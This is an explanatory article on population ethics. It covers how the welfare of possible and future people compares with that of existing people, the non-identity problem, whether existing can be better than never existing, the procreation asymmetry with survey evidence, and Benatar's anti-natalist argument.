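# Comparing the Welfare of Possible Future People with That of Existing People

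## Existing, future and possible people

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Most of ethics is about how to treat a fixed set of people. Having a child changes that set, and so, less obviously, does building a railway, because it affects who meets and has children together. Such choices raise the question of how much the welfare of someone who might be created matters compared with that of someone already alive.

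Suppose a hospital has money for one more treatment. It can operate on Marta, who will die at 60 without the operation and at 80 with it. Or it can pay for fertility treatment that will allow a couple to have a son, Leo, who will live to 80. Marta and Leo would be equally happy in every year of their lives, and the effects on everyone else (the parents' joy, the grief of Marta's friends) balance out. Should the hospital extend Marta's life by 20 years or enable Leo to be born?

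Many people side with Marta. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, describes a widespread opinion that longer happy lives are better than new happy lives when total welfare is the same, and perhaps even when they produce less of it. Masny (2025) agrees that the opinion is popular but says a fully compelling justification for it is hard to find.

### Four categories of people

Marta is an existing person because she is alive at the time of the choice. Leo is a possible person because his existence depends on what the hospital does. If the hospital operates on Marta, Leo is a merely possible person, someone who could have existed but never does. A future person is someone not yet alive who will exist whatever the hospital chooses.

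These labels apply only relative to a particular choice. If the couple pay for their own treatment, Leo will exist whatever the hospital does. If the hospital must then choose between Marta's operation and a screening programme that will one day save Leo from dying at 60, he is a future person. If it faces the same decision when he is ten, he is an existing person. The label changes even though his life may be the same in all three versions.

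In everyday speech, "future people" are those who will exist, and "possible people" are those who might. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan explains why these definitions are inadequate for a moral theory, because the two groups overlap. Suppose a hospital pays for the fertility treatment that leads to Leo's birth. Before the treatment, Leo is both a possible person and a future person. Anyone who says that future people's interests count and possible people's don't must then both count Leo's interests and ignore them. Saying that Leo becomes a future person only once the hospital decides to pay doesn't solve the problem, because his moral status would then change whenever the hospital changed its mind.

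The relative definitions remove the overlap, but under them surprisingly few people are future people. McMahan uses himself as an example. His parents met at his mother's university, and if she had gone to a different one, McMahan would never have existed. He was therefore a possible person relative to her choice of university, and also relative to his father's choice of job, which affected when the couple conceived.

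### Welfare and the zero level

Philosophers in this field usually use a number to represent how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. If each happy year counts as one unit, Marta's lifetime welfare is 60 or 80. A life above zero is worth living. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) describes such a life as one whose intrinsically good elements more than compensate for the intrinsically bad ones. In a life at exactly zero, the good and bad elements balance. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, calls this a "neutral life".

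Some lives have negative value. McMahan's examples in the earlier paper are infants with Lesch-Nyhan syndrome, or with a severe skin disease that also attacks the linings of the digestive and respiratory tracts. Their lives are very short and full of pain that the ordinary goods of infancy don't offset. McMahan gives such a life a value of minus 100 but warns readers not to take the figure seriously, and the same warning applies to all such numbers. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, assumes only rough comparability, which means that two people may not be exactly equally well off even if neither is worse off than the other. Numbers make arguments easier to follow, but there is reason to doubt an argument that depends on their being exact.

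A life can have a welfare level of zero, but someone who never exists has no life to measure. Philosophers disagree about whether it still makes sense to compare a life with never existing.

### Three kinds of choice

Parfit distinguishes three kinds of choice. In a same-people choice, all and only the same people would ever live, whichever option we take. In a same-number choice, our decision affects who will ever live but not how many people there will be. In a different-number choice, it also affects the number.

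Choosing between Marta's operation and the screening programme is a same-people choice. Both people exist either way, and the hospital decides only which of them gets the extra 20 years.

| Same people | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on Marta | 80 | 60 |
| Fund the screening | 60 | 80 |

The fact that Leo isn't alive yet raises no special puzzle about harm here. In Parfit's illustration, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and it wounds a child a hundred years later. Without the glass, the child would still have existed and would not have been hurt, so the careless act harmed the child in the ordinary sense.

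In a same-number choice, every option has the same number of people, but not all the same people. Suppose a couple will have exactly one child, and one of their decisions determines whether they have Leo or a different child, Nina, who would die at 60.

| Same number | Leo | Nina |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 80 | never exists |
| Second option | never exists | 60 |

The choice between Marta's operation and the fertility treatment is a different-number choice. One option contains one more person than the other.

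| Different number | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on Marta | 80 | never exists |
| Fund fertility treatment | 60 | 80 |

Most moral thinking concerns same-people choices, but Parfit argues that such choices are rarer than they seem. A large social policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and after a century or two the community may include nobody who would have been born under the alternative. He asks how many of his readers would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Where we can't predict these effects, he thinks we can ignore them and treat the choice as a same-people one.

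### Person-affecting and impersonal principles

*The Conception of Possible People* (Davies 1984) describes two simple answers that utilitarians have given to the question of how we should rank the rows of these tables. The impersonal answer is that we should do what most reduces misery and increases happiness. The person-affecting answer is that we should do what harms people least and benefits them most. These answers differ in practice only when we can affect who exists.

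The best-known impersonal principle is the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever has it. If *N* people live and their average welfare is *Q*, the value of the outcome is

*V* = *N* × *Q*.

*Population Ethics* compares 100 people at level 10 with 200 people at level 5. Both populations total 1,000, so on the total view they are equally good. In the hospital's case, the total view clearly favours funding the fertility treatment, which yields 60 + 80 = 140, over operating on Marta, which yields 80. Marta's operation would have to give her more than 80 extra years for the total view to favour it.

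On a person-affecting view, the value of an outcome depends on its value for particular people. Parfit's slogan for the idea is "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the hospital turns Marta away, that is worse for Marta. If it turns the couple away, there is no Leo for whom this is worse. So the hospital should operate. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit points out that this reasoning tacitly assumes that conceiving a person can't benefit that person. If we instead count Leo's 80 years as a benefit to him, a person-affecting principle may lead back to the total view.

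One objection to the total view is that it implies a couple make the world worse if they decline to have a happy child they could have without making anyone worse off. The most prominent objection concerns large populations. A million people at welfare level 80 have a total welfare of 80 million. A hundred million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 100 million, so their world is better on the total view. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Defenders of the total view reply that human intuition handles very large numbers badly, that a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it, and that every rival theory has unwelcome implications too. The last reply has some force, because person-affecting views run into trouble even in a case with only one child.

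### The non-identity problem

A couple want a child as soon as possible. The woman has a temporary illness that will give any child she conceives now a disability, but it will be gone in two months. They decide not to wait, and they have a daughter, Ada, whose life is worth living. Suppose Ada's welfare is 50. If the couple had waited, they would have had a different child, whose welfare would have been 80.

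Parfit, who devised this case with a different name and numbers, says that Ada's parents haven't harmed her. A child conceived two months later would have grown from a different egg and sperm, and would have been as different from Ada as an ordinary sibling is. If her parents had waited, Ada would never have existed. Since her life is worth living, their decision wasn't worse for her, and if it had no bad effects on others, it was worse for nobody. In that case, anyone who thinks that what is bad must be bad for someone has no objection to the decision. Yet most people who consider such cases think it would have been better to wait, and the difficulty of explaining why is called the non-identity problem.

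Waiting to conceive would not have benefited either child the couple could have had, because a later conception would have produced a different child. Parfit compares the claim that "the couple's child" would have been better off born later with the remark that children are taller now than they were 100 years ago. The remark is true, but "they" doesn't refer to any child who has grown, and "the couple's child" likewise covers two different children. He contrasts the couple with a woman who plans to conceive in a few months and needs treatment now if her child is to escape a disability. The treatment doesn't alter when she conceives, so refusing it is worse for the very child she will have. A person-affecting principle can therefore give grounds for objecting to her refusal but not to the couple's choice, although in each case a child has a disability that a little care would have avoided.

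An impersonal principle covers both. Parfit proposes one for choices between outcomes with the same number of people: the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. That explains why the couple should have waited. It doesn't extend to choices in which the numbers differ, and in those choices several principles that agree about the couple, including the total view, conflict with one another. A few philosophers instead keep the person-affecting intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* cites David Boonin, who concludes that such choices aren't wrong when the life created is worth living. This is hard to accept at the scale of whole societies. A policy of using up natural resources could lower the quality of life for centuries and still be worse for no one who ever lived, because it also changed who came to exist.

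### Uncertain outcomes

So far every option has had a known result. Suppose instead that Marta's operation is as chancy as a coin toss: heads, she lives to 80; tails, she dies at 60 as she would have anyway. Her expected welfare is the average of the possible levels, each weighted by its probability:

½ × 80 + ½ × 60 = 70.

The figure of 70 is a way of ranking gambles, not a level Marta would reach in either outcome. By this measure, the operation is better for her than a drug that would certainly get her to 68.

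Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the fertility treatment works. If the coin lands heads, Leo lives to 80, and if it lands tails, he never exists. To calculate his expected welfare in the same way, we need a number for his welfare if he never exists, and it isn't obvious that there is one. A defender of the total view can avoid this difficulty by averaging the total welfare in the two outcomes. The total is 140 on heads and 60 on tails, so the expected total is 100, which still exceeds the 80 from an operation on Marta that is certain to work.

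### How the debate began

The modern debate grew out of a defence of utilitarianism against the objection that it obliges us to produce as many children as possible, so long as their happiness exceeds their misery. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means only that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. He imagined a country, Fervia, whose king announces a great increase in the happiness of the Fervians because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will rise, but none of the original Fervians will be any happier. Narveson thought that people who see a moral gain in the birth of a happy child make the same mistake as the king. He argued that the birth does not increase the child's happiness, since the child had no earlier,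 less happy state.

Narveson later described this as the continuing theme of two further papers, in 1973 and 1978. In the 1973 paper, "Moral Problems of Population", he writes that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". Broome (2005) quotes this line as a succinct statement of our most common intuition.

Parfit (1976) challenged that position in *Rights, interests, and possible people*. As Davies reports the argument, Parfit distinguished future people, who will exist whichever way we act, from possible people, who will exist only if we act in one way. He described a couple who know that any child they conceive will live for a few years, never develop, and often be in pain. Conceiving such a child seems clearly wrong. Parfit argued that to explain why, we must either allow that being conceived can affect a person for better or worse, or adopt an impersonal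 principle. His other paper of that year, *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, used the non-identity problem to argue directly against Narveson.

McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the procreation asymmetry, the view that a life's being bad is a reason not to create it, while its being good is no reason, or only a weak one, to create it. Narveson accepted the asymmetry, and by 1978 he had added a rule that people who choose to have a child should, other things equal, have the happier of the children they could have. McMahan objected that Narveson wasn't entitled to this rule, because breaking it makes no one worse off than they would otherwise have been. The rule therefore concedes something to the impersonal theory that Narveson had set out to avoid.

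## Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

McMahan's objection to Narveson assumes that if a couple never conceive the happier of two possible children, that child is no worse off, which some dispute. Comparativism is the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. In its usual form, it holds that existing is better for anyone whose welfare is above zero, worse for anyone whose welfare is below zero, and equally good for anyone whose welfare is zero. Noncomparativism is the view that such comparisons are never true.

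Ordinary talk often sounds comparativist. People with good lives say they feel lucky to have been born. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, says this feeling makes sense if the actual world is better for them than one in which they were never born. This comparison also has an odd implication. Many people alive today would probably not exist if the First World War had never happened, so the interviewers ask whether the war was better for them. Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, reports Ralf Bader's alternative suggestion that people who are glad to exist may really be glad that they didn't die much earlier.

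### The argument against comparison

Suppose Ann is alive and has a good life. John Broome's argument, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote in *The Value of Existence*, goes as follows:

1. If existing is better for Ann than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her.
2. Nothing can be worse for someone who never exists.
3. So existing is not better for Ann than never existing.

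In support of the second step, Broome says that if a person had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". By the same reasoning, if Ann's life were full of agony, existing wouldn't be worse for her either.

Epicurus argued similarly that death isn't bad for us, since once we are dead there is nobody for it to be bad for. But Greaves told Koehler and colleagues that the cases differ. If Marta dies at 60 when she could have lived to 80, she exists at some time in both outcomes, so we can compare the two lives. Davies reports that Parfit once argued that if we can't affect people for the better by conceiving them, we can't benefit them by saving them. Davies was half inclined to accept this, because telling a killer he has greatly harmed your friend seems to miss the point. Noncomparativists needn't accept Parfit's conclusion, however, because a rescue gives someone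 a longer life instead of a shorter one.

Noncomparativism is hard to accept when combined with a person-affecting view. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a choice between two futures of the same size but with entirely different people in them. Everybody has an excellent life in one and a hellish life in the other, and people alive today fare equally well either way. If existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, neither future is better for anyone than the other. So anyone who thinks that one outcome can be better than another only by being better for someone can't say that the excellent future is better. Most noncomparativists, including Broome and Parfit, therefore reject that restriction. Comparativists can keep it if they can find a mistake in the argument about Ann.

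### Whether anything can be worse for someone who never exists

R. M. Hare rejected the second step. He discussed a couple who must decide whether to abort a fetus that will probably become a severely disabled child. If they abort it, they can have a different, healthy child, whom Davies calls Andrew. If they don't, they will have no more children. Hare wanted the couple to weigh the interests of both Andrew and the child the fetus would become, adjusting for the chance that each would be born. He admitted that nobody would be taking existence away from Andrew, since Andrew doesn't have it yet. But if existing would have been good for Andrew, Hare wrote, "surely it was a harm to him not to exist".

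Hare and Broome both accept the link in the first step, that if existing is better for someone than never existing, then never existing would be worse for them. Broome thinks it absurd that never existing could be worse for someone, so he concludes that existing can't be better. Hare starts from the claim that existing would be good for Andrew, and concludes that never existing harms him.

Davies objects that the harm Hare describes needs a victim, and there is none if the couple never conceive Andrew. Suppose they save money to buy clothes for a child they hope to have. Their saving serves the child's interests only if the child is born. Otherwise it serves nobody's interests, and they will spend the money on something else. Davies thinks the couple should compare the two possible families, judging each by the interests of the people in it. This comparison may still favour having Andrew,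 if his interests and his parents' would be easier to satisfy, but it doesn't assume that he loses anything if he is never conceived.

Davies also tries to explain what is wrong with conceiving a child whose life would be miserable. Once alive, such a child has an interest in not existing, and the parents have acted against that interest even though they haven't made the child worse off than it would otherwise have been. Similarly, someone can act in a person's interests without affecting her. A parent who sets up a trust fund that a daughter will learn of only if she becomes destitute has acted in the daughter's interests, even if the daughter never needs the money.

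Melinda Roberts tries to supply what Hare's claim lacks by assigning a welfare level of zero to people who don't exist. She argues that in a world without Nora, Nora has no properties, and that an empty set of properties adds up to zero. On this view, if Nora's life is at minus 20, never existing would have been better for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that "wellbeing presupposes being", and that Roberts contradicts herself, because having zero welfare is itself a property. Even a life at zero has goods and bads to add up, but a world without Nora contains none of hers.

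A more radical proposal is that Nora exists even in a world where she never lives. Timothy Williamson defends necessitism, the view that everything that exists does so necessarily. On this view, if Nora had never lived, she would still have existed as a merely possible person, with no body and no experiences. Pummer finds this attractive because it means there is someone for whom never living could be worse. Ingmar Persson also holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings, a position that Bykvist and Campbell (2020) discuss in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*. Even if there are such beings, it is hard to see how anything could go badly for them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that a merely possible person has any welfare, as opposed to a range of welfare levels she might have had.

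In *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), Greaves and John Cusbert look for a way to reject the second step without adding to what exists. They point out that some things would be true of a person even if that person had never existed. If Tom had never existed, he wouldn't have seen Mary. Ameena's house would also have been free of him, and nobody objects that there would have been no Tom for it to be free of. Tom has to exist to see Mary, but he doesn't have to exist for it to be true that he doesn't see her. So we need a reason to think that "never existing is worse for Ann" requires Ann to exist, as "Tom sees Mary" requires Tom to.

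Greaves and Cusbert suggest that a sentence like "Existing is better for Ann than never existing" compares two ways things could go for Ann, rather than relating two outcomes to Ann herself. The two ways are having the life she has and having no life at all, and we can describe and compare them whether or not she exists. A noncomparativist may answer that "better for Ann" means that Ann has more welfare, and that never existing comes with no amount of welfare, not even zero. Greaves and Cusbert think this begs the question, because the meaning of "better for" is part of what is in dispute.

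Greaves and Cusbert also argue that Broome's premises lead to trouble even when we compare two outcomes in which the person exists. Suppose Connie never exists, but could have lived at a welfare level of 20 or 10. Comparativists and noncomparativists agree that the outcome with 20 is better for her. But if nothing can be better or worse for someone who doesn't exist, this isn't true in the actual world. Now suppose we extend the idea behind Broome's first step, and say that such a comparison must be true in every possible world if it is true in any. Then it couldn't have been true even if Connie had existed. The same goes for everyone who might never have existed, so nothing is ever better for anyone. This shows that something is wrong with the premises, at least once we extend them, but it doesn't show that comparativism is true. Greaves and Cusbert conclude only that the view is coherent.

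### Comparing from a world where the person exists

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that nothing can be worse for someone who never exists, but they reject the first step. They treat "better for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs. States of affairs are abstract, so they are available for comparison even when they don't come about. Since Ann is alive, she is available too, and it can be true that existing is better for her than never existing, and that never existing is worse for her. It doesn't follow that if she had never existed, that *would have been* worse for her, because the relation needs a person and she would have been missing.

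Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the first step seems so obvious because we are used to comparing outcomes that both contain the person concerned. If an operation is better for Marta than a drug, then the drug would have been worse for her if she had taken it instead. The same doesn't hold for preferences when the person exists in only one of the outcomes. Ann can prefer the world as it is to a world without her, but in a world without her she wouldn't prefer anything.

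Arrhenius and Rabinowicz still need to say what makes existing better for Ann, given that she has no welfare level in the outcome where she never exists. They propose asking what her guardian angel, who cares only about her, would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer that she exist if her life would be good, and that she never exist if it would be full of misery. They acknowledge that this may be circular, since preferring something for Ann's sake may just mean preferring it because it is better for her. Another difficulty is that a noncomparativist could agree about what the angel would prefer, but explain the preference by saying that Ann's life would be *good* for her.

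Other writers reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. In *Being and Betterness*, Johansson (2010) argues that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but that Roberts and Nils Holtug defend the comparison with faulty metaphysics. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends comparisons for people who do exist. It traces the arguments against them to an ambiguity that arises when the alternatives bring different standards of comparison, or none.

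On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's position, the truth of a comparison can, awkwardly, depend on what we do. If the hospital funds the fertility treatment, Leo will exist, and existing will be better for him than never existing. If it doesn't, there will be no Leo for whom anything is worse. The same thing happens with bad lives. If we could create people with hellish lives and decide not to, nobody exists for whom our decision was better, so a strict person-affecting principle absurdly implies that it wasn't better at all. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz avoid this by adopting a wider principle from Holtug, on which one outcome is better than another only if it *would be* better for someone who would exist if either came about. The people with hellish lives would have existed if we had created them, so refraining can count as better.

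Pummer objects that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view still makes too much depend on whether someone exists. Suppose that a thing becomes a person once it has enough of some property that comes in very small degrees, such as a mental capacity. In one case, the thing just passes the threshold, and a person called Lucy exists for one second before it is destroyed. In another, it is destroyed just before reaching the threshold, and Lucy never exists. In both cases, Lucy could have had 80 years of good life. If death is bad for people because it deprives them of good life, then Lucy suffers a great loss in the first case. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, as on noncomparativism, she suffers no loss in the second. We can make the life she could have had 1,080 years long, or longer, so that the gap between the two verdicts grows without limit while the difference between the cases remains tiny.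 Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing is worse for Lucy too.

This argument depends on how bad death is for someone who has only just become a person. Pummer assumes that death can be very bad even for someone with little psychological connection to her future self. Those who think that a one-second-old person with barely any mental life loses very little by dying can say that hardly anything is lost in either case, and so treat the two almost alike.

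### Good for a person without being better for her

McMahan accepts the argument against comparison but thinks that creating someone can still benefit them. He says that "better for" is comparative, so if existing is better for Ann, never existing is worse for her. "Good for" doesn't imply this, because saying that existing is good for Ann only means that her life is worth living, which we can judge by looking at her life alone.

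McMahan calls a good that a person receives by being caused to exist an existential benefit. An ordinary benefit goes to someone who exists independently of the act. Leo's life would be an existential benefit to him, and Marta's 20 extra years would be an ordinary one. McMahan also distinguishes comparative benefits, whose absence would have been worse for the recipient, from noncomparative benefits, which are good for the recipient even though their absence would not have been worse for them. He offers a counterexample, which he calls Same Possible Person, to the claim that existential benefits are always noncomparative.

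In the version of the case about Leo, a couple has three options: have Leo, who will live to 80; have Leo, who will live to 60; or have no child. Either life would be worth living.

| | Leo lives to 80 | Leo lives to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with his other possible life | better for him | worse for him |
| Compared with never existing | good for him, but not better | good for him, but not better |

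The 80-year life is the same benefit in both rows. It is comparative when the alternative is a shorter life for Leo and noncomparative when the alternative is Leo never existing. McMahan thinks the 20 years Leo would gain over the shorter life matter as much as 20 extra years would to someone already alive. If Leo gets the shorter life, he can truly say that another choice would have been better for him.

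Choices like this are rare because of the non-identity problem. McMahan therefore considers a variant, Different Possible People, in which the couple can have Leo, who would live to 80, or Nina, who would live to 60, or no child. If they have Nina, she has no complaint like Leo's and can say only that being born was good for her. Having Nina still seems worse than having Leo, but perhaps not as bad as giving Leo the shorter of his two possible lives. McMahan takes this as some support for the idea that noncomparative benefits count for less than comparative ones of the same size. The support is modest, since it comes from a difference in what Leo and Nina can say about the choice, and 20 fewer years are lived in either case.

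The middle position handles the choice between an excellent future and a hellish one better than strict noncomparativism does. On the middle position, excellent lives would be good, and hellish lives bad, for the people who lived them. That is a reason to choose the excellent future even if it isn't better for anyone.

The weak point of McMahan's view is the idea that something can be good for a person without being better for them than anything else. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that many philosophers instead start with comparisons and derive degrees of goodness from them. In *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, Rabenberg (2024) argues that no outcome has noncomparative value for anyone, but leaves open whether one outcome can be better for someone than another. If Rabenberg is right, the noncomparative claims McMahan keeps cannot be true, while the comparative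 claims he gives up could still be. McMahan can answer that we seem able to tell that a life of unrelieved pain is bad for the person living it without first deciding what to compare it with.

### Weighing a new life against a living person's

A noncomparativist with a person-affecting view will favour Marta in the hospital's choice between her 20 extra years and Leo's life of 80 years, and would do so even if she gained only one extra day. But a noncomparativist can instead take an impersonal view and count Leo's 80 years in full. Noncomparativism therefore allows us to give priority to living people but doesn't by itself require it.

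For a full comparativist, never existing would be worse for Leo by 80 years, while missing the operation would be worse for Marta by only 20. If we simply add up gains and losses, the hospital should fund the fertility treatment, as on the total view. Someone who still sides with Marta can no longer argue that only she can be worse off, and needs another reason. Roberts, for instance, accepts that never existing can be worse for a person but, according to Pummer, denies that this kind of loss matters morally. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's position also lets Leo's life count, as long as we ask what would be better for people who would exist under at least one of the options.

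Comparativism also makes the repugnant conclusion harder to avoid. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this with three populations, to which we can give illustrative numbers:

| | One million people | Another 99 million people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 each | never exist | 80 million |
| B | 81 each | 1 each | 180 million |
| C | 2 each | 2 each | 200 million |

B is better than A for the original million. If comparativism is true, B is also better for the other 99 million, whose lives are just worth living. B is then better than A for everyone who would exist in either, so it is hard to deny that B is better overall. C contains the same people as B, with more total welfare and no inequality, so C seems better than B. It would follow that C, in which everyone's life is barely worth living, is better than A. Noncomparativists can resist the step from A to B because, on their view,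 existing isn't better for the 99 million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave open whether we should accept the conclusion or doubt one of the principles that lead to it.

On McMahan's view, Leo's 80 years are a real benefit, but we may give them less weight than the same number of years for Marta. At half weight, they count for 40 years, twice what Marta would gain from the operation. At a quarter, the two options are equal. The hospital should operate only if a year of Leo's life counts for less than a quarter as much as a year of Marta's.

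## The asymmetry between creating bad lives and creating good ones

Giving Leo's years less weight than Marta's seems acceptable partly because his life would be good. Suppose instead that the fertility treatment would give the couple a child who lived for two years in constant pain. Few people would say that this pain matters only a quarter as much as the same pain in a child who already exists. The hospital seems to have a strong reason not to pay for the treatment. Yet philosophers have usually assumed that, according to common sense, the happiness Leo would have gives the hospital no reason to create him. The procreation asymmetry combines these two judgements.

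### Reasons, outcomes and requirements

McMahan originally claimed, in 1981, that a life's being worth living provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create it. Spears (2019) points out in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* that later writers often drop the words in brackets and insist that there is no reason at all. The dispute below is about this stricter claim, until we come to weaker versions.

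Nils Holtug states the asymmetry as a claim about the value of outcomes, on which adding a person with a bad life makes an outcome worse, but adding a person with a good life doesn't make it better. A third version, in Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, is about what morality requires of us.

| Version | Creating a miserable person | Creating a happy person |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | there is a strong reason not to | there is no reason to |
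| Outcomes | makes the outcome worse | doesn't make the outcome better |
| Requirements | we must not | we needn't |

One can accept the claim about reasons and reject the claim about outcomes. Suppose Vera thinks happy lives make the world better, so it would be better if Leo existed. She also thinks our reasons to help come from people who need something from us, and that nobody needs to be created. A miserable child would need relief from the moment it existed, so Vera sees a reason not to create one. She sees no reason to create Leo, though she would be pleased to learn he had been born. Johann Frick defends the claim about reasons in a related way, arguing that our reasons to promote people's welfare are conditional on their existing.

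Vera has to explain why the value of a happy life gives us no reason to act when the badness of a miserable one does. McMahan doesn't see how she could. He thinks that if one outcome is impartially better than another, there must be some reason to bring it about, although other reasons may outweigh it.

The claim about requirements is the easiest to accept. We aren't required to give a kidney to a stranger, but it would do a great deal of good and we have a reason to do it. Having a happy child could also be something we have a reason to do but aren't required to do.

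### What surveys find

Many defenders of the asymmetry assume that it is intuitive and look for a theory that fits it, so it matters whether people actually find it intuitive.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested the claim about outcomes on Americans they recruited online. Participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss). In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of one million neutral people and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person at +100 or −100, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In a second experiment, 369 people each judged either a happy or an unhappy addition to a world that was either empty or contained 10 billion neutral people.

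| World before the addition | Person added | Mean rating | Distance from 4 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million people | happy | 5.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| One million people | unhappy | 3.08 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Empty | happy | 5.64 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Empty | unhappy | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| 10 billion people | happy | 4.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10 billion people | unhappy | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

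The effect size is the mean answer's distance from 4 divided by the standard deviation of the answers, and researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. Participants thought that adding a happy person made the world better by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse, and the two judgements did not differ significantly in strength in either experiment. If participants had held the asymmetry, they would have rated adding a happy person at about 4. The researchers had predicted that the unhappy person would count for more. Participants in the first experiment also slightly favoured adding a neutral person (4.23), but the symmetry remained when the researchers controlled for this.

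Other results in the same paper suggest that these judgements aren't very stable. When asked what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be good, participants answered 62 per cent on average, although they were told that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. In another experiment, with 482 participants, some chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 and one with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at +10. On average they preferred the smaller one. Others compared the same civilisations with the signs reversed, and preferred the one with the extra 1,000 people at −10. Both groups seem to have judged by average welfare. In a commissioned review, *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Bruers reports only weak confidence in the finding of symmetry and expects people's views to depend on which other populations they could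 choose.

People may also judge acts differently from outcomes. Caviola and colleagues suggest that their participants might forbid creating a miserable person but regard creating a happy one as good but optional. In preliminary studies, people wanted a larger share of happy people when asked whether they would press a button to create a population. The average answer was roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, a report by the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group. These answers are weak evidence about the asymmetry itself, because pressing the button creates miserable people as well as happy ones. Someone could refuse to press it and still see a reason to create a happy person when nobody else is affected.

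Spears had participants read about a couple with two children who were deciding whether to have a third, then classify various facts as a moral reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. In two samples, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 per cent counted a very good life as a reason for and a very bad life as a reason against. Only 12.5 per cent of the first sample and 15.1 per cent of the second gave the asymmetric answer.

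Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that these options leave out what defenders of the asymmetry believe. A participant told that a third child would be very happy might conclude that the parents needn't worry about a serious illness, or that the child's joys would make up for its pains. In neither case would she be treating the joys as a reason to create the child, but "reason for" was the closest answer available. Aaron also notes that support was weaker when Spears described the child's quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10. Even at 10, no more than about 47 per cent counted it in favour of having the child.

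Spears answers, in *Reply to Aaron* (2022), that intuitions are supposed to come before theory. If it takes so much philosophical sophistication to isolate the asymmetry, he says, it is "just another scholarly proposition". Surveys can test whether the asymmetry has enough support to count as common sense that any theory must respect, though he doesn't claim that they could show it to be false. The evidence so far suggests that the claim about outcomes lacks that support, at least among Americans who answer online questionnaires. The evidence about reasons is harder to interpret, because Aaron is right that joys can make up for pains without being a reason to create anyone.

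### Reason-giving weight and cancelling weight

Every life contains some suffering. Suppose Leo's life would contain 100 units of good and 20 of bad, for a welfare of 80. If the bad in his life is a reason not to create him, but the good is not a reason to create him, the couple seem to have a reason against having Leo and nothing to outweigh it. By this reasoning, it would be wrong to have almost any child, unless the birth did enough good for other people.

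Hardly anyone thinks this about ordinary parenthood. McMahan explains why by distinguishing two ways the good things in a possible life can matter. They have *reason-giving weight* if they provide a reason to create the person. They have *cancelling weight* if they offset the bad things in the same life, so that the bad things no longer count against creating the person.

| The good in Leo's life has | Reason to create him | Reason not to create him |
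|---|---|---|
| neither kind of weight | 0 | 20 |
| cancelling weight only | 0 | 0 |
| both kinds, in full | 80 | 0 |

The middle row describes the usual view of parenthood. The couple may have Leo, but any moral reason to do so comes from the interests of other people. Medicine offers a familiar example of cancelling weight. A doctor who saves Marta's life exposes her to another 20 years of headaches and bereavements, but we don't hold these against the doctor, because the good in those years makes up for them.

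Either kind of weight can also be partial. Suppose that good things cancel only half their own size in bad things. A life with 30 units of good and 20 of bad is worth living, but the good would cancel only 15 units of the bad, leaving a reason not to create it. Some philosophers believe that it is bad to create people whose welfare is positive but below some threshold, and a discount on cancelling weight would support their view. McMahan finds it more plausible to discount only reason-giving weight.

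### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

David Benatar accepts the conclusion that cancelling weight allows most people to avoid. In his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm to the person who does so. The argument rests on four claims:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if there is nobody to enjoy that good.
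4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless there is somebody whom it deprives.

On Benatar's view, Leo's pains would be bad and their absence would be good, so in this respect never existing is better than living. His pleasures would be good, but if he never existed, nobody would be deprived of them, so in this respect never existing is no worse. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, however happy Leo would be. Even a life of bliss that contained a single pinprick would be a harm to the person who lived it. Benatar means this as a claim about what is better for the person, and leaves open whether happy people make the world better.

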